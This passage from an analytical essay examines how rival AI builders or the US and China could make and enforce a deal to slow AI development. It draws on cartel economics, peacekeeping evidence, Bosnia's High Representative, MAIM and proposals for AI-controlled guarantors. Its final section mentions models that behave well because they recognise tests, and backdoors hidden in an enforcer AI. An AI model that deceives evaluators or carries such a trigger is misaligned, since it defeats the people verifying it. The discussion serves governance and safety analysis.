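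### How AI differs from the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven differences between nuclear technology and AI. The table's last column shows how each might affect builders partway through a deal.

| Difference | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI | Likely effect partway through a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | States paid for it and controlled it | Mostly private companies develop it | A government may promise to stop work that it doesn't run |
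| Secrecy | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | More public and international | Builders have fewer secrets to trade |
| Impact and spread | Few sites and unclear economic value | In use across the economy, and easier to enter | Stopping costs more, and outsiders can carry on |
| Visibility of the risks | Easy to understand | Subtle or dependent on theory | Leaders may see less reason to accept any exposure |
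| Difficulty of safety | Bombs and power plants do not adapt | Systems are complex and adaptive | The joint system may go wrong after the separate ones have closed |
| Verification | Tests and missiles are easier to observe | Harder to check from outside | Neither side can be sure that the other has taken its step |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can always hit back | No obvious limit | A small lead held in reserve could be decisive |

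The entry on secrecy is less accurate than it was in 2021, because leading developers now keep secret much of how they train their models. Most of the other differences make the interval more dangerous for AI builders than it was for the nuclear powers. The worst may be that AI's strategic value has no limit, so a builder could gain from cheating at any stage.

Zaidi and Dafoe also note that radical proposals were respectable then because two cities had just been destroyed. There may be no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers before anyone has to decide. On the other hand, the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's great powers do. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that nuclear-style governance could suit AI if the dangerous systems need large resources and physical assets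 that outsiders can monitor. That condition matters particularly in a transition, when each side needs to see what the other has given up.

### An order for builders

A full merger between builders would involve at least four steps, and each exposes them in a different way.

| Step | Who is exposed | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop separate training | Whichever builder really stops, if the other carries on in secret | Yes, but not the lost time |
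| Reveal secrets | The leader, whose methods could help its rival catch up, and the trailing builder, which may reveal how weak it is | No |
| Pool computing power | The builder whose chips are on the other's territory | Only if the host agrees |
| Transfer control to a joint system | Whichever builder shuts down first, and both if the system is faulty | Probably not |

Stopping should probably come first, because it is the easiest step to reverse and the other three are more dangerous during a race. A pause favours the leader, which keeps its lead while the pause lasts. A trailing builder might accept a short pause on those terms but not a long one, so the leader would have to offer something else soon. If only the trailing builder stopped, it would be like rebels who disarm while the government keeps its army.

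Information is the obvious thing for the leader to offer, and the lesson of 1946 is that both sides should disclose things of similar value at the same time. The trailing builder might list its data centres and chips on the same day the leader describes its strongest unreleased model. Either could then leave the deal without having gained much at the other's expense. They could begin with less sensitive material, as Lilienthal's consultants proposed. The testing practices that Washington and Beijing expect to exchange fit that description. Training methods are much more sensitive, because a rival that learns one keeps it if the deal fails.

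If the builders pool their computing power, they will need the consultants' other idea, a balance of facilities. They could put the joint project's data centres in several countries so that no host controlled most of the chips. But this would protect them less than it would have in 1946, when a government that seized a plant would still have needed about a year to make bombs. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished model might be able to use the model the same day. The builders could reduce this danger by keeping only part of the model at each site, so that a government that seized one site would not get a working model.

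The builders would also have to decide who gives the orders. If the trailing builder sent its researchers to a joint laboratory managed by the leader, it would be like a civil war faction that merged its troops with the other side's without getting a share of the command. To be safer, it would need a say in each training run and each change to the system's objective, perhaps through controls that work only when both builders agree. That right would have to continue after the system was built, or the trailing builder would have a reason to leave just before the right expired.

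Transferring control to the joint system is like giving up the last weapon, so no schedule of small steps can make it completely safe. If one builder shuts down its remaining systems a week before the other, it is defenseless against its rival for that week. The builders would have to finish and test the joint system first, then shut down their own systems at the same time. But a joint system capable enough to take over is also worth stealing, so the builders would be most tempted to defect just before the deal was complete.

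## Detecting and punishing cheating

Two builders about to replace their own AI systems with a joint one each have a last chance to cheat, and they may have no court to turn to. Members of an illegal cartel have a similar problem. If one secretly cuts its prices, the others can't complain to the authorities without confessing, so they have to make cheating unprofitable themselves.

### How patient the members have to be

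Suppose two companies each earn C = 50 a year while they keep to their agreement. If one cheats, it earns D = 90 that year, but as punishment the other stops cooperating for good, and both earn P = 10 a year from then on. Each company values a payment next year at δ times the same payment today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the company's patience.

Cooperating forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth D now plus P in every later year, or D + δP/(1 − δ). A company should therefore keep its promise if

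C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

In the example, the threshold is (90 − 50)/(90 − 10), or 0.5. Cooperation can last as long as both companies value next year's money at least half as much as this year's. Nearly every healthy company is more patient than that, so cartels ought to be easy to maintain.

They are harder to maintain when cheating takes time to discover. If the cheat collects 90 a year for k years before the other company responds, δ multiplied by itself k times has to reach 0.5:

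| Years of cheating before the response | Lowest δ at which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

### Secret price cuts and false alarms

The economist George Stigler argued in "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964) that secret price cuts are a cartel's main difficulty. Rivals can't see the discount itself, only that some customers have left, which also happens for innocent reasons. Large customers make cheating more tempting, because one secret discount can win a big part of the market. Stigler thought the best defence was to fix each member's share of the market, since a member that can't keep the extra sales gains nothing by cutting its price. Governments that buy by sealed bid and open the bids in public unintentionally help cartels, because every member learns which members cut their prices.

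In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled how a cartel can cooperate when its members can't tell cheating from bad luck. In their model, each company sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody produced too much, or that demand was weak. The members therefore start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, and go back to cooperating after a fixed time. This threat keeps everyone from cheating. But weak demand sometimes sets off a price war anyway, and the members have to fight it even though they all know that nobody cheated. If they didn't, any of them could cheat next time and blame demand.

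Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and δ is 0.95. In a year when no company cheats, there is a 10 per cent chance that bad sales will start a price war. Cheating raises that chance to 60 per cent. A two-year war would cost each company about 66, so the added risk would cost a cheating company about 31 after discounting, which is less than the 40 it gains. A three-year war would cost about 90 and the added risk about 43, which is just enough to deter cheating. With three-year wars, however, even companies that never cheat spend an average of three years in every thirteen fighting each other.

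### What holds real cartels together

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, tested ideas like these on 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. These cartels lasted eight years on average, somewhat longer than in most older studies. Levenstein and Suslow used survival analysis, like the researchers on civil wars. They separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that died a "natural death" when members cheated, quarrelled or lost the market to outsiders.

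About a third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, a plan for what to do when a member sold more or less than its quota. A company that sold 1,100 tonnes against a quota of 1,000 might have to buy 100 tonnes from a member that had fallen short. Members of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, discussed such an arrangement while the FBI was secretly recording them. Cartels with a scheme were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse on their own, and Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels that have to punish are not stable.

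Threats may still be useful despite this evidence. Members never have to carry out a threat that works, so the data on retaliation come mostly from cartels where deterrence had already failed. Retaliation may also be a symptom of a cartel in trouble, and companies that trust each other may find it easier to agree on compensation. The evidence on cartels that collapsed on their own is also thin, since only about one in six, or roughly thirteen, broke up before the authorities intervened. Regardless of the statistics, compensation has the advantage that members don't need to know why somebody oversold, so they don't have to start a price war over bad luck.

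Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating was common but was the main cause of breakup in only six of the cartels. Members of many others tolerated small violations or punished them lightly. Companies close to bankruptcy were a bigger threat to a cartel, because they cared too little about the future to keep cooperating. Cartels that relied on a trade association were less likely to break up on their own, perhaps because the association could collect figures that members would not have trusted each other to report.

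In the oldest cartel in the sample, three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics and rubber, fixed prices and market shares from 1971 to 1999. According to the European Commission, a Swiss consultancy called AC-Treuhand later ran much of the system. It gathered each producer's sales figures, calculated how far each had strayed from its quota and organised the meetings where they argued about these deviations. The producers could not take the papers listing the quotas out of its offices. Around 1992 they quarrelled so badly that they later disagreed about whether a new cartel had replaced the old one or the old one had only worked poorly for a while.

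The cartel survived the quarrel but ended when Akzo, one of the producers, reported it to the Commission in return for immunity from fines. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only 1,000 euros, because nobody had expected it to punish a consultant. In 1993, American authorities had made amnesty automatic for the first cartel member to confess before an investigation, and applications rose from about one a year to two a month.

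Amnesty mostly exposes cartels that a member has already lost interest in, because companies choose carefully what to confess. In 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc, already caught in a vitamins cartel, told the authorities about another in methionine, an animal feed additive. The methionine cartel had stopped raising prices much because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, which was still profitable because its two members controlled the whole world market.

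Individual employees don't share the company's reasons for staying quiet. Whistleblowers set off the investigations into the lysine, citric acid, ferrosilicon and chemical tanker cartels. AI builders could offer rewards and protection to any engineer who reported a breach. A large secret training run would be hard to carry out without engineers, any of whom could report it. The offer would probably work better in California than in a country that treats such a report as treason.

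Better detection can also look like failure at first. Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, studied 126 cartels that the European Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011. When an authority improves its methods, the weakest cartels collapse at once, so those it catches next are more stable and have lasted longer. The average age of detected cartels falls only later, as the threat of discovery shortens the lives of new ones. The European data fit the initial rise in age, but only five of the cartels had formed after the 2002 leniency programme, so Zhou relied on American cases for the later fall. If inspectors of an AI deal began finding violations that were years old, the inspections might have improved.

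### When cheating wins for good

The cartel calculation assumes that a rival can punish a cheat. If a builder gained a decisive strategic advantage by cheating, its rival could no longer do so. The builder would get 90 every year, while cooperation would still yield only 50, so no value of δ could make cooperation the better choice.

Patience would even make the problem worse. An extra 40 a year forever is worth 80 to a builder whose δ is 0.5, and 400 to one whose δ is 0.9. A government that plans for the next century makes a reliable partner in an ordinary cartel, but it has the most to gain from winning permanently.

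In practice, a builder could rarely be sure that cheating would succeed. Suppose it wins for good with probability q and otherwise suffers the usual punishment. In an average later year it then gets 90q + 10(1 − q), and putting this in place of P gives

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q)

δ has to be at least 0.67 if the builder has a 25 per cent chance of winning, and at least 0.83 if it has a 40 per cent chance. At 50 per cent, no amount of patience is enough. The payoffs represent how much the builder values each outcome, so a builder that would be nearly as happy with half the future as with all of it is much easier to deter. If it valued complete victory at only 60, cooperation would remain possible until its chance of winning reached 80 per cent.

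An AI deal therefore needs punishments that arrive before the cheat has won, but they don't have to be as severe as possible. A mild punishment that reliably stops a project halfway could be enough, while a severe one that comes a month too late has no effect on the decision to cheat.

### Better ideas or a hidden project

If a builder's new model is much better than its rival expected, the builder may have broken a limit on training or had a good idea. The rival faces Green and Porter's problem, but with less information. When demand for a chemical falls, every producer's sales usually fall, and the producers can compare figures. But a good idea may belong to only one company, which has good reason to keep it secret.

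Most alarms could easily be false. If one builder in twenty cheats in a given year, and a surprising jump follows 60 per cent of the time when a builder cheats and 10 per cent when it doesn't, about three-quarters of the jumps will come from honest builders. A price war over a false alarm costs money, but the members can return to cooperation afterwards, whereas a cyberattack on an honest builder's data centre might end the deal or start a war.

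Stigler's remedy suggests limiting something that the parties can count. Fixed market shares work because sales are easier to see than discounts. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on chips and how their owners use them. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing only what their owners had declared, and that nobody had a large undeclared one. (They would also need to know what the resulting system was aiming at, which a count of chips can't tell them.)

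The second task is much harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken advanced chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The high estimate is more than five times the low one, even though the American government was trying to track these chips. Under a deal, the receiving government and the chip makers would help the inspectors, so the count should be more accurate, but the inspectors would still have to find the chips already in circulation.

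Builders could also copy the compensation schemes. If one made a surprising advance, it could give the other the method or an equivalent amount of computing time, and nobody would have to decide whether it had cheated. This would reduce the reward for honest discoveries, and it would work only if the advance was small enough that the builder could still be held to its promise. For the small, frequent advances of ordinary research, it seems much better than retaliation.

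### Keeping punishment possible

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, is meant to ensure that a state could still stop a rival that was close to gaining dominance through AI. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. Advocates of MAIM think it could be stable if states took care to maintain it. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

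MAIM doesn't require rivals to sign anything, which is a large advantage when they can't agree. But it depends on spotting a dangerous project in time, and a false alarm leads to sabotage. A state that expects an attack might also hide its project or spread it out, which would make another false alarm more likely.

The second proposal builds the means of punishment into a treaty. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan it recommends, Plan A, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and puts both countries in a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040* presents Plan A as advice and doesn't predict that governments will take it.

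Progress is reversible because, if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing. The rival might hold a kill switch for each new data centre, or the centres might stand in third countries, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan. In its example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines without killing anyone or starting a world war. A country whose computing power had grown tenfold under the deal would lose nine-tenths of it if it were caught cheating. In the cartel calculation, this keeps P low and q small.

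The switches would not erase what people had learned. If research in those years had found a way to train a dangerous system on a tenth of the hardware, each side could still build one after nine-tenths of the chips were destroyed. The plan is meant to limit this risk by slowing the improvement of algorithms and letting progress come mostly from additional chips.

#### A covert project

No kill switch could reach a hidden project, so Plan A depends on any such project being too small to matter. According to the interview summary, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The first inspection hardware would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new centre, which is cheap for a treaty of this importance.

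In one branch of the designers' analysis, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s when the world has 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research. The project would therefore have about one two-hundredth of the computing power of all the open research. If progress depends mainly on computing power, the project should fall steadily behind.

Inspectors could account for every large data centre and still miss the covert project, because one per cent of 200 million chips is two million, four times as many as the project uses. The plan also relies on the covert project being slow. Publishing the open projects' research helps each side see what the other is doing, but it would also speed up the covert project by giving it ideas to copy. This is a further reason for the designers to prefer progress through chips, which are harder to copy than papers.

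How well detection would work is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". The obvious danger is a powerful new algorithm that needs little compute. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one reader asks how a deal could remain stable if both governments knew of an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligences in secret. Each government would have to fear the algorithm enough not to use it, even though its rival might be using it. That requires much more agreement about the danger than a deal with working inspections does.

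#### How the deal would weaken

The designers also plan for the deal's decline and devote a supplement to it. One reader in the same discussion thinks they expect the deal to fall apart eventually and return everyone to a race. On this reading, the slowdown is worth having only if AI safety research gets further ahead in the meantime. The deal then has to last only long enough for that, which is an easier standard than lasting forever.

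The cartel calculation gives a reason to expect deterrence to weaken. As algorithms improve, q rises because a hidden project of the same size is more likely to win. Suppose q starts at 10 per cent and rises by five points a year. After eight years it reaches 50 per cent, and the threat of punishment no longer deters anyone. If both sides could predict that year, each would want to cheat shortly before it and, expecting the other to do the same, earlier still. It helps if nobody knows the date, or if inspections improve faster than algorithms. In the scenario, the parties are very confident by 2040 that there is no covert project.

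#### Nothing between a warning and destruction

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half an agreement, because it details how to make computing power visible and how to destroy it, but not how the United States and China would decide which uses to allow. If China thought that an American company had gone slightly over a limit, it would have no procedure for settling the matter, and destroying the company's data centres would be absurd. The United States would know this, so small violations might go unpunished until they added up to a large one.

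Cartels that last have punishments milder than a price war. An AI builder that went over its limit could lose an equal amount of computing time the next month, or accept extra inspectors. An independent body could decide how large the breach was, much as AC-Treuhand did for the peroxide producers, and report it without revealing either side's secrets.

A second objection in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that the power to destroy both sides' chips could also be used for purposes unrelated to cheating. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain in some other dispute by using this power, since the United States would lose more. This seems a serious problem for any punishment that can be used without proof of an offence. Requiring an agreed inspector to turn a key as well would reduce the risk of misuse, but a cheat might then escape punishment by delaying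 or corrupting the inspector.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking the law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

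The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to the companies agreeing to do it together, because subscribers would then get worse products for their money than competition would have given them. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade, and want an injunction and treble damages (three times the harm they can prove).

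*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If a court accepted this argument, it would be risky for companies even to ask for permission.

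The public statements may not amount to an agreement, since four executives can each say that slowing down would be wise without promising each other anything. It would be harder to defend a compromise objective by arguing that there was no agreement, because the builders would have to write down the terms and one or more of them would stop competing altogether.

The government has shown little interest in a waiver. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". By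 October, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were trying to keep smaller rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Antitrust experts are a little more welcoming. Most of those asked in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. For example, the Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to challenge it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

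Antitrust law may not allow AI companies to agree on a slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. AI companies could argue that their danger is much greater, but their case would still be uncomfortably similar to the society's. Sharing a method for testing models is easier to defend, because it needn't reduce competition.

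The legal risk also makes cheating more attractive. If expected damages and legal costs reduced the value of cooperation from 50 a year to 40, the patience needed to sustain it would rise from 0.5 to about 0.63. The monitoring could add to the risk, since authorities tend to suspect a cartel when competitors regularly exchange figures on their output. Companies might therefore be unable to make a deal that they can both verify and defend in court.

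Neither a treaty between Washington and Beijing nor a law requiring every American company to slow down would have this problem. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But a company that slowed down because the law required it would be relying on the government to restrain its rivals as well.

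## Outside guarantors

A company that slows down because the law requires it is relying on its government as a guarantor, or outside enforcer. Guarantors matter most to a party that has disarmed, as in Walter's explanation of why so few civil wars end by agreement. They also help parties that are still armed, by making an attack on them less likely to succeed. Suppose again that A would attack B once its chance of winning passed 60 per cent, and that each side's chance equals its share of all the weapons. If A has 300 weapons and B has 100, A's chance is 75 per cent. If a guarantor with 100 weapons would fight for B, A's chance falls to 60 per cent, which is just low enough to deter it.

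A guarantor may also have to interpret the settlement. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, someone has to decide whether a run split between two data centres counts as one run or two.

A guarantor has to do little until someone breaks the settlement, so the parties have to judge beforehand whether it will act. It needs enough force, a reason to use it, and the will to stay after taking losses. Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement relied on a UN force of about 2,500. In April 1994, as the genocide began, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

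A guarantor with a strong interest in the country can be dangerous too. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus in 1960. In 1974, Greece's military government backed a coup there, and Turkey invaded in response and has kept troops in the north ever since. Britain had bases on the island but stopped neither the coup nor the invasion. Greece and Turkey each cared more about their own community in Cyprus than about the settlement.

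### Do peacekeepers keep the peace?

Walter tested whether outside guarantees help settlements succeed, using 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990 (reviewed in Kane 2019, *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*). A settlement counted as a success if the parties negotiated it, the opposition survived and peace lasted five years. Settlements with an outside guarantee succeeded more often, and those with stronger guarantees succeeded more often still. Walter rated a public promise as weak, at least 500 troops as moderate and at least 10,000 as strong. The pattern also held among the 17 wars in which the parties at least tried to negotiate, though that is a small sample.

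Outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway, which would make the guarantees look more effective than they are. To check for this, Walter examined each of the 17 cases and found that the parties' progress in carrying out their agreements was closely tied to when outside troops arrived and left. This is some evidence that the troops mattered, but troops may also leave because an agreement is already failing.

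The political scientist Page Fortna dealt with selection more directly in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), a study of civil wars that stopped, at least briefly, in the decade after the Cold War. Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, so a simple comparison of places with and without them understates what they achieve. After allowing for how difficult each case was, Fortna estimated that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half.

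Kane cites another study in which 58 per cent of 216 peace agreements ended the violence for at least five years. If a guarantor halved the risk of breakdown at every moment, the chance of an agreement with those odds lasting five years would rise to about 76 per cent (the square root of 0.58). That is a large improvement, but about one agreement in four would still fail.

Later researchers have mostly agreed with Fortna about what happens after a ceasefire. In "Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?" (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti matched conflicts where the UN had intervened with similar ones where it had not. UN missions made peace last longer after a war had stopped, but did nothing to shorten wars still under way. "Beyond Keeping Peace" (2014), by Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, followed African conflicts month by month and found more benefit during wars. Raising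 a mission from no troops to 10,000 was associated with about 70 per cent fewer battle deaths, while unarmed observers made no clear difference. The two results are compatible, since a war can become less deadly without ending.

Fortna also found that small missions with the parties' consent often did as well as larger ones with a mandate to use force. The small missions could not have defeated a determined army, but they helped by watching both sides, calming disputes over accidents and giving each side some assurance about what the other was doing.

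This matters for Washington and Beijing because other countries could do that work even though they could not overpower either government. The closest evidence is Fortna's earlier study of 48 ceasefires in wars between states. Kane reports that peace lasted longer where agreements defined compliance, provided for monitoring, limited activities likely to cause tension and set up ways to handle accidents. By this standard, the US-China incident channel needs a definition of an incident more than it needs military enforcement.

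But the civil war evidence comes almost entirely from countries much weaker than the states behind the peacekeepers. A small mission may succeed partly because stronger states could reinforce it, as they did in Sierra Leone. After rebels there captured about 500 peacekeepers in May 2000, Britain sent troops and the UN force grew to more than 17,000. Nobody could reinforce a mission that way against the United States or China.

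### Bosnia's High Representative

Few countries have had a guarantor as powerful as Bosnia's, or had one for as long. The Bosnian war began in 1992 and killed about 100,000 people. It ended with an agreement that the leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia reached at an American air base near Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995.

The Dayton agreement kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two largely self-governing "entities". Republika Srpska, mainly Serb, has 49 per cent of the territory. The Federation, mainly Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) and Croat, has the rest. Each of the three peoples has a member of the joint presidency and can block decisions in the national parliament.

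The agreement had separate military and civilian guarantors. NATO led about 60,000 soldiers who kept the armies apart, and a much smaller European Union force is still there. A foreign official, the High Representative, had the final word on what the civilian terms meant but at first could not enforce them. Local leaders obstructed the settlement for two years. The settlement is overseen by the Peace Implementation Council, a group of about 55 states and organisations. In December 1997 the council agreed in Bonn that the High Representative could impose laws and remove officials.

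High Representatives used these "Bonn powers" heavily for the next decade. They imposed a national flag and common number plates, which no longer showed which side of the wartime line a driver came from. Property laws they imposed in 1999 helped people recover about 200,000 homes that others had occupied. They created a border police and a state court. They also removed well over a hundred officials, including the president of Republika Srpska in 1999 and the Croat member of the national presidency in 2001. In 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day over the failure to arrest suspected war criminals. Under strong pressure from Ashdown and NATO, local politicians agreed to merge the armies.

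The war has not resumed, probably more because of the foreign soldiers than the decrees. It is easier to credit the decrees with the results on homes and number plates, because local leaders had plainly failed to agree on those issues.

#### A shield for local leaders

Critics have long argued that the same powers let Bosnian politicians avoid compromise. Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the High Representative to a colonial viceroy in "Travails of the European Raj" (2003). Christopher Geidt, who advised two early High Representatives, argues in "Bosnia deserves better than permanent probation" (EUalive) that many local leaders act provocatively "precisely because the High Representative's powers shield them from consequences". A politician who might lose votes by accepting an unpopular compromise can instead refuse it, let the High Representative impose it, and then campaign against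 foreign rule.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. For about fifteen years from 2006, High Representatives used their powers much less, yet Bosnian leaders did not become noticeably better at compromising. They may still have expected a High Representative to step in, since the powers remained. But they also had vetoes that let them obstruct, and nationalist voters who would have rewarded obstruction even without a foreign official.

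The dispute over state property, which includes land and buildings that belonged to the former Yugoslavia, remains unresolved after both approaches. The High Representative's office has repeatedly asked the national parliament for a law on who owns it, and on 2 December 2026 the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, still called this an urgent obligation, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026). Investment projects are on hold until ownership is settled.

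The office was supposed to close in 2007 and then in 2008. The Peace Implementation Council then replaced the deadline with five objectives and two conditions, several of which remain unmet. Geidt wants a planned exit because he thinks endless supervision doesn't push anyone to take responsibility, while an abrupt withdrawal would leave a vacuum.

#### When the guarantors disagree

By 2026 the states backing the office were quarrelling over who should hold it. Christian Schmidt, High Representative since 2021, stepped down under American pressure, according to Tageblatt's *US-Diplomat soll in Bosnien Machtvakuum verhindern* (2026). France, Germany and Britain rejected the United States' favourite to replace him, and the United States threatened consequences, as Rathfelder (2026) reported in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*. In July the United States insisted on an Italian diplomat, Antonio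 Zanardi Landi. European states wanted a Frenchman, René Troccaz, who they thought would better represent the European Union's interests, according to Mavrak (2026), in *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku*.

The Council's steering board made Crishock, Schmidt's American deputy, acting High Representative from 1 July and aimed to choose a successor by 14 July. It had not chosen one when it met in Sarajevo on 1 December, as Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reported. Crishock holds all the formal powers of the office, but the High Representative has no police or soldiers to carry out a decree and depends on the states behind the office to act against anyone who ignores it. Šajinović (2026), in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*, therefore expects that even a permanent successor will have no real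 power without those states' joint support.

Their willingness to stay is also fading. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed in the summer that the EU, like the United States, wants the office closed, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). Bosnian Serb leaders have good reason to wait. One of them, Ana Trišić Babić, said in November that the mission should have ended long ago, according to *ТРИШИЋ БАБИЋ* (2026) from Srna, Republika Srpska's official news agency. States that guaranteed an AI deal could lose their authority in the same way, without any of them announcing that it had abandoned its promise.

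### A guarantor built for the purpose

The United States and China have no stronger state to guarantee an agreement between them. Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements proposes that they jointly create an impartial military force as the guarantor. The force would be strong enough to deter either side from breaking the deal, and AI systems bound to enforce the treaty would control it.

A world police force of this kind has never been feasible with people in charge. If it were strong enough to restrain great powers, each of them would do almost anything to capture it, and a government could influence its officers through their home countries, families and careers. Forethought argues that AI systems could be harder to capture because the two sides would design the systems' motives together, and that those motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. An AI force also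 wouldn't withdraw because ten of its soldiers had died or because voters had lost interest in a distant country.

AI might interpret the treaty too. Forethought suggests that parties to private bets on difficult moral questions choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the question's wording in advance and test the model for fairness. Two governments could use a similar procedure to decide whether a divided training run had broken a limit. They would still have to agree on the model and the wording, but they could do so before either knew which side the answer would favour.

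#### Machines that bind their owners

Each country could instead bind itself by giving AI systems the authority to retaliate if the other side defected, even when retaliating would no longer benefit the country. The Soviet Union built a crude version called Dead Hand, meant to launch its missiles if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. Forethought thinks AI could do this much more precisely, answering a small breach with a small response.

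A country could also install a system that would damage the country itself if its leaders broke the deal. In the earlier example, A gets 50 from an equal split but could get 80 by fighting once it had pulled ahead. If the system would destroy more than 30 units of A's gains, A would do better to keep the deal, even after pulling ahead.

The difficulty is convincing B that the device works. If B fights now, it gets 40. If it trusts the device and A pulls ahead, B gets 50 with a real device and 20 with a fake one. B should therefore accept only if it is at least two-thirds sure the device is real. Forethought suggests mutual inspection but admits that an inspector may find it hard to tell what the other side's system would do. A would also have to be unable to switch the device off later, when it had the motive and better engineers.

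#### Trusting the design

A joint enforcer avoids part of this problem, because both sides would be present while their engineers built it. But the claim that it would be "easy to verify" is the weakest step in the argument. Developers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Either country might also hide a backdoor, a secret instruction that changes the system's behaviour when it receives a particular signal. The country with better AI researchers would be better at both hiding backdoors and finding them, so the weaker country, which needs the guarantor more, would have more reason to distrust it.

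If the two countries could overcome all this, they could arguably skip the enforcer and build an AI with a compromise objective. But the enforcer may be easier to specify and check, because it only has to protect an agreed division of resources, while the compromise AI would have to understand everything both countries want.

#### Guarding the guarantor

Whoever controls the guarantor could control everything. In the example at the start of this section, A has 300 weapons, B has 100 and the guarantor has 100. If A captures the guarantor, its chance of beating B rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The danger grows with A's lead. If A reaches 900 weapons and B still has 100, the guarantor needs 500 to keep A's chance at 60 per cent, which makes it five times as strong as B. If the two countries disarm completely and rely on the guarantor, nothing can stop it if it malfunctions or somebody takes it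 over.

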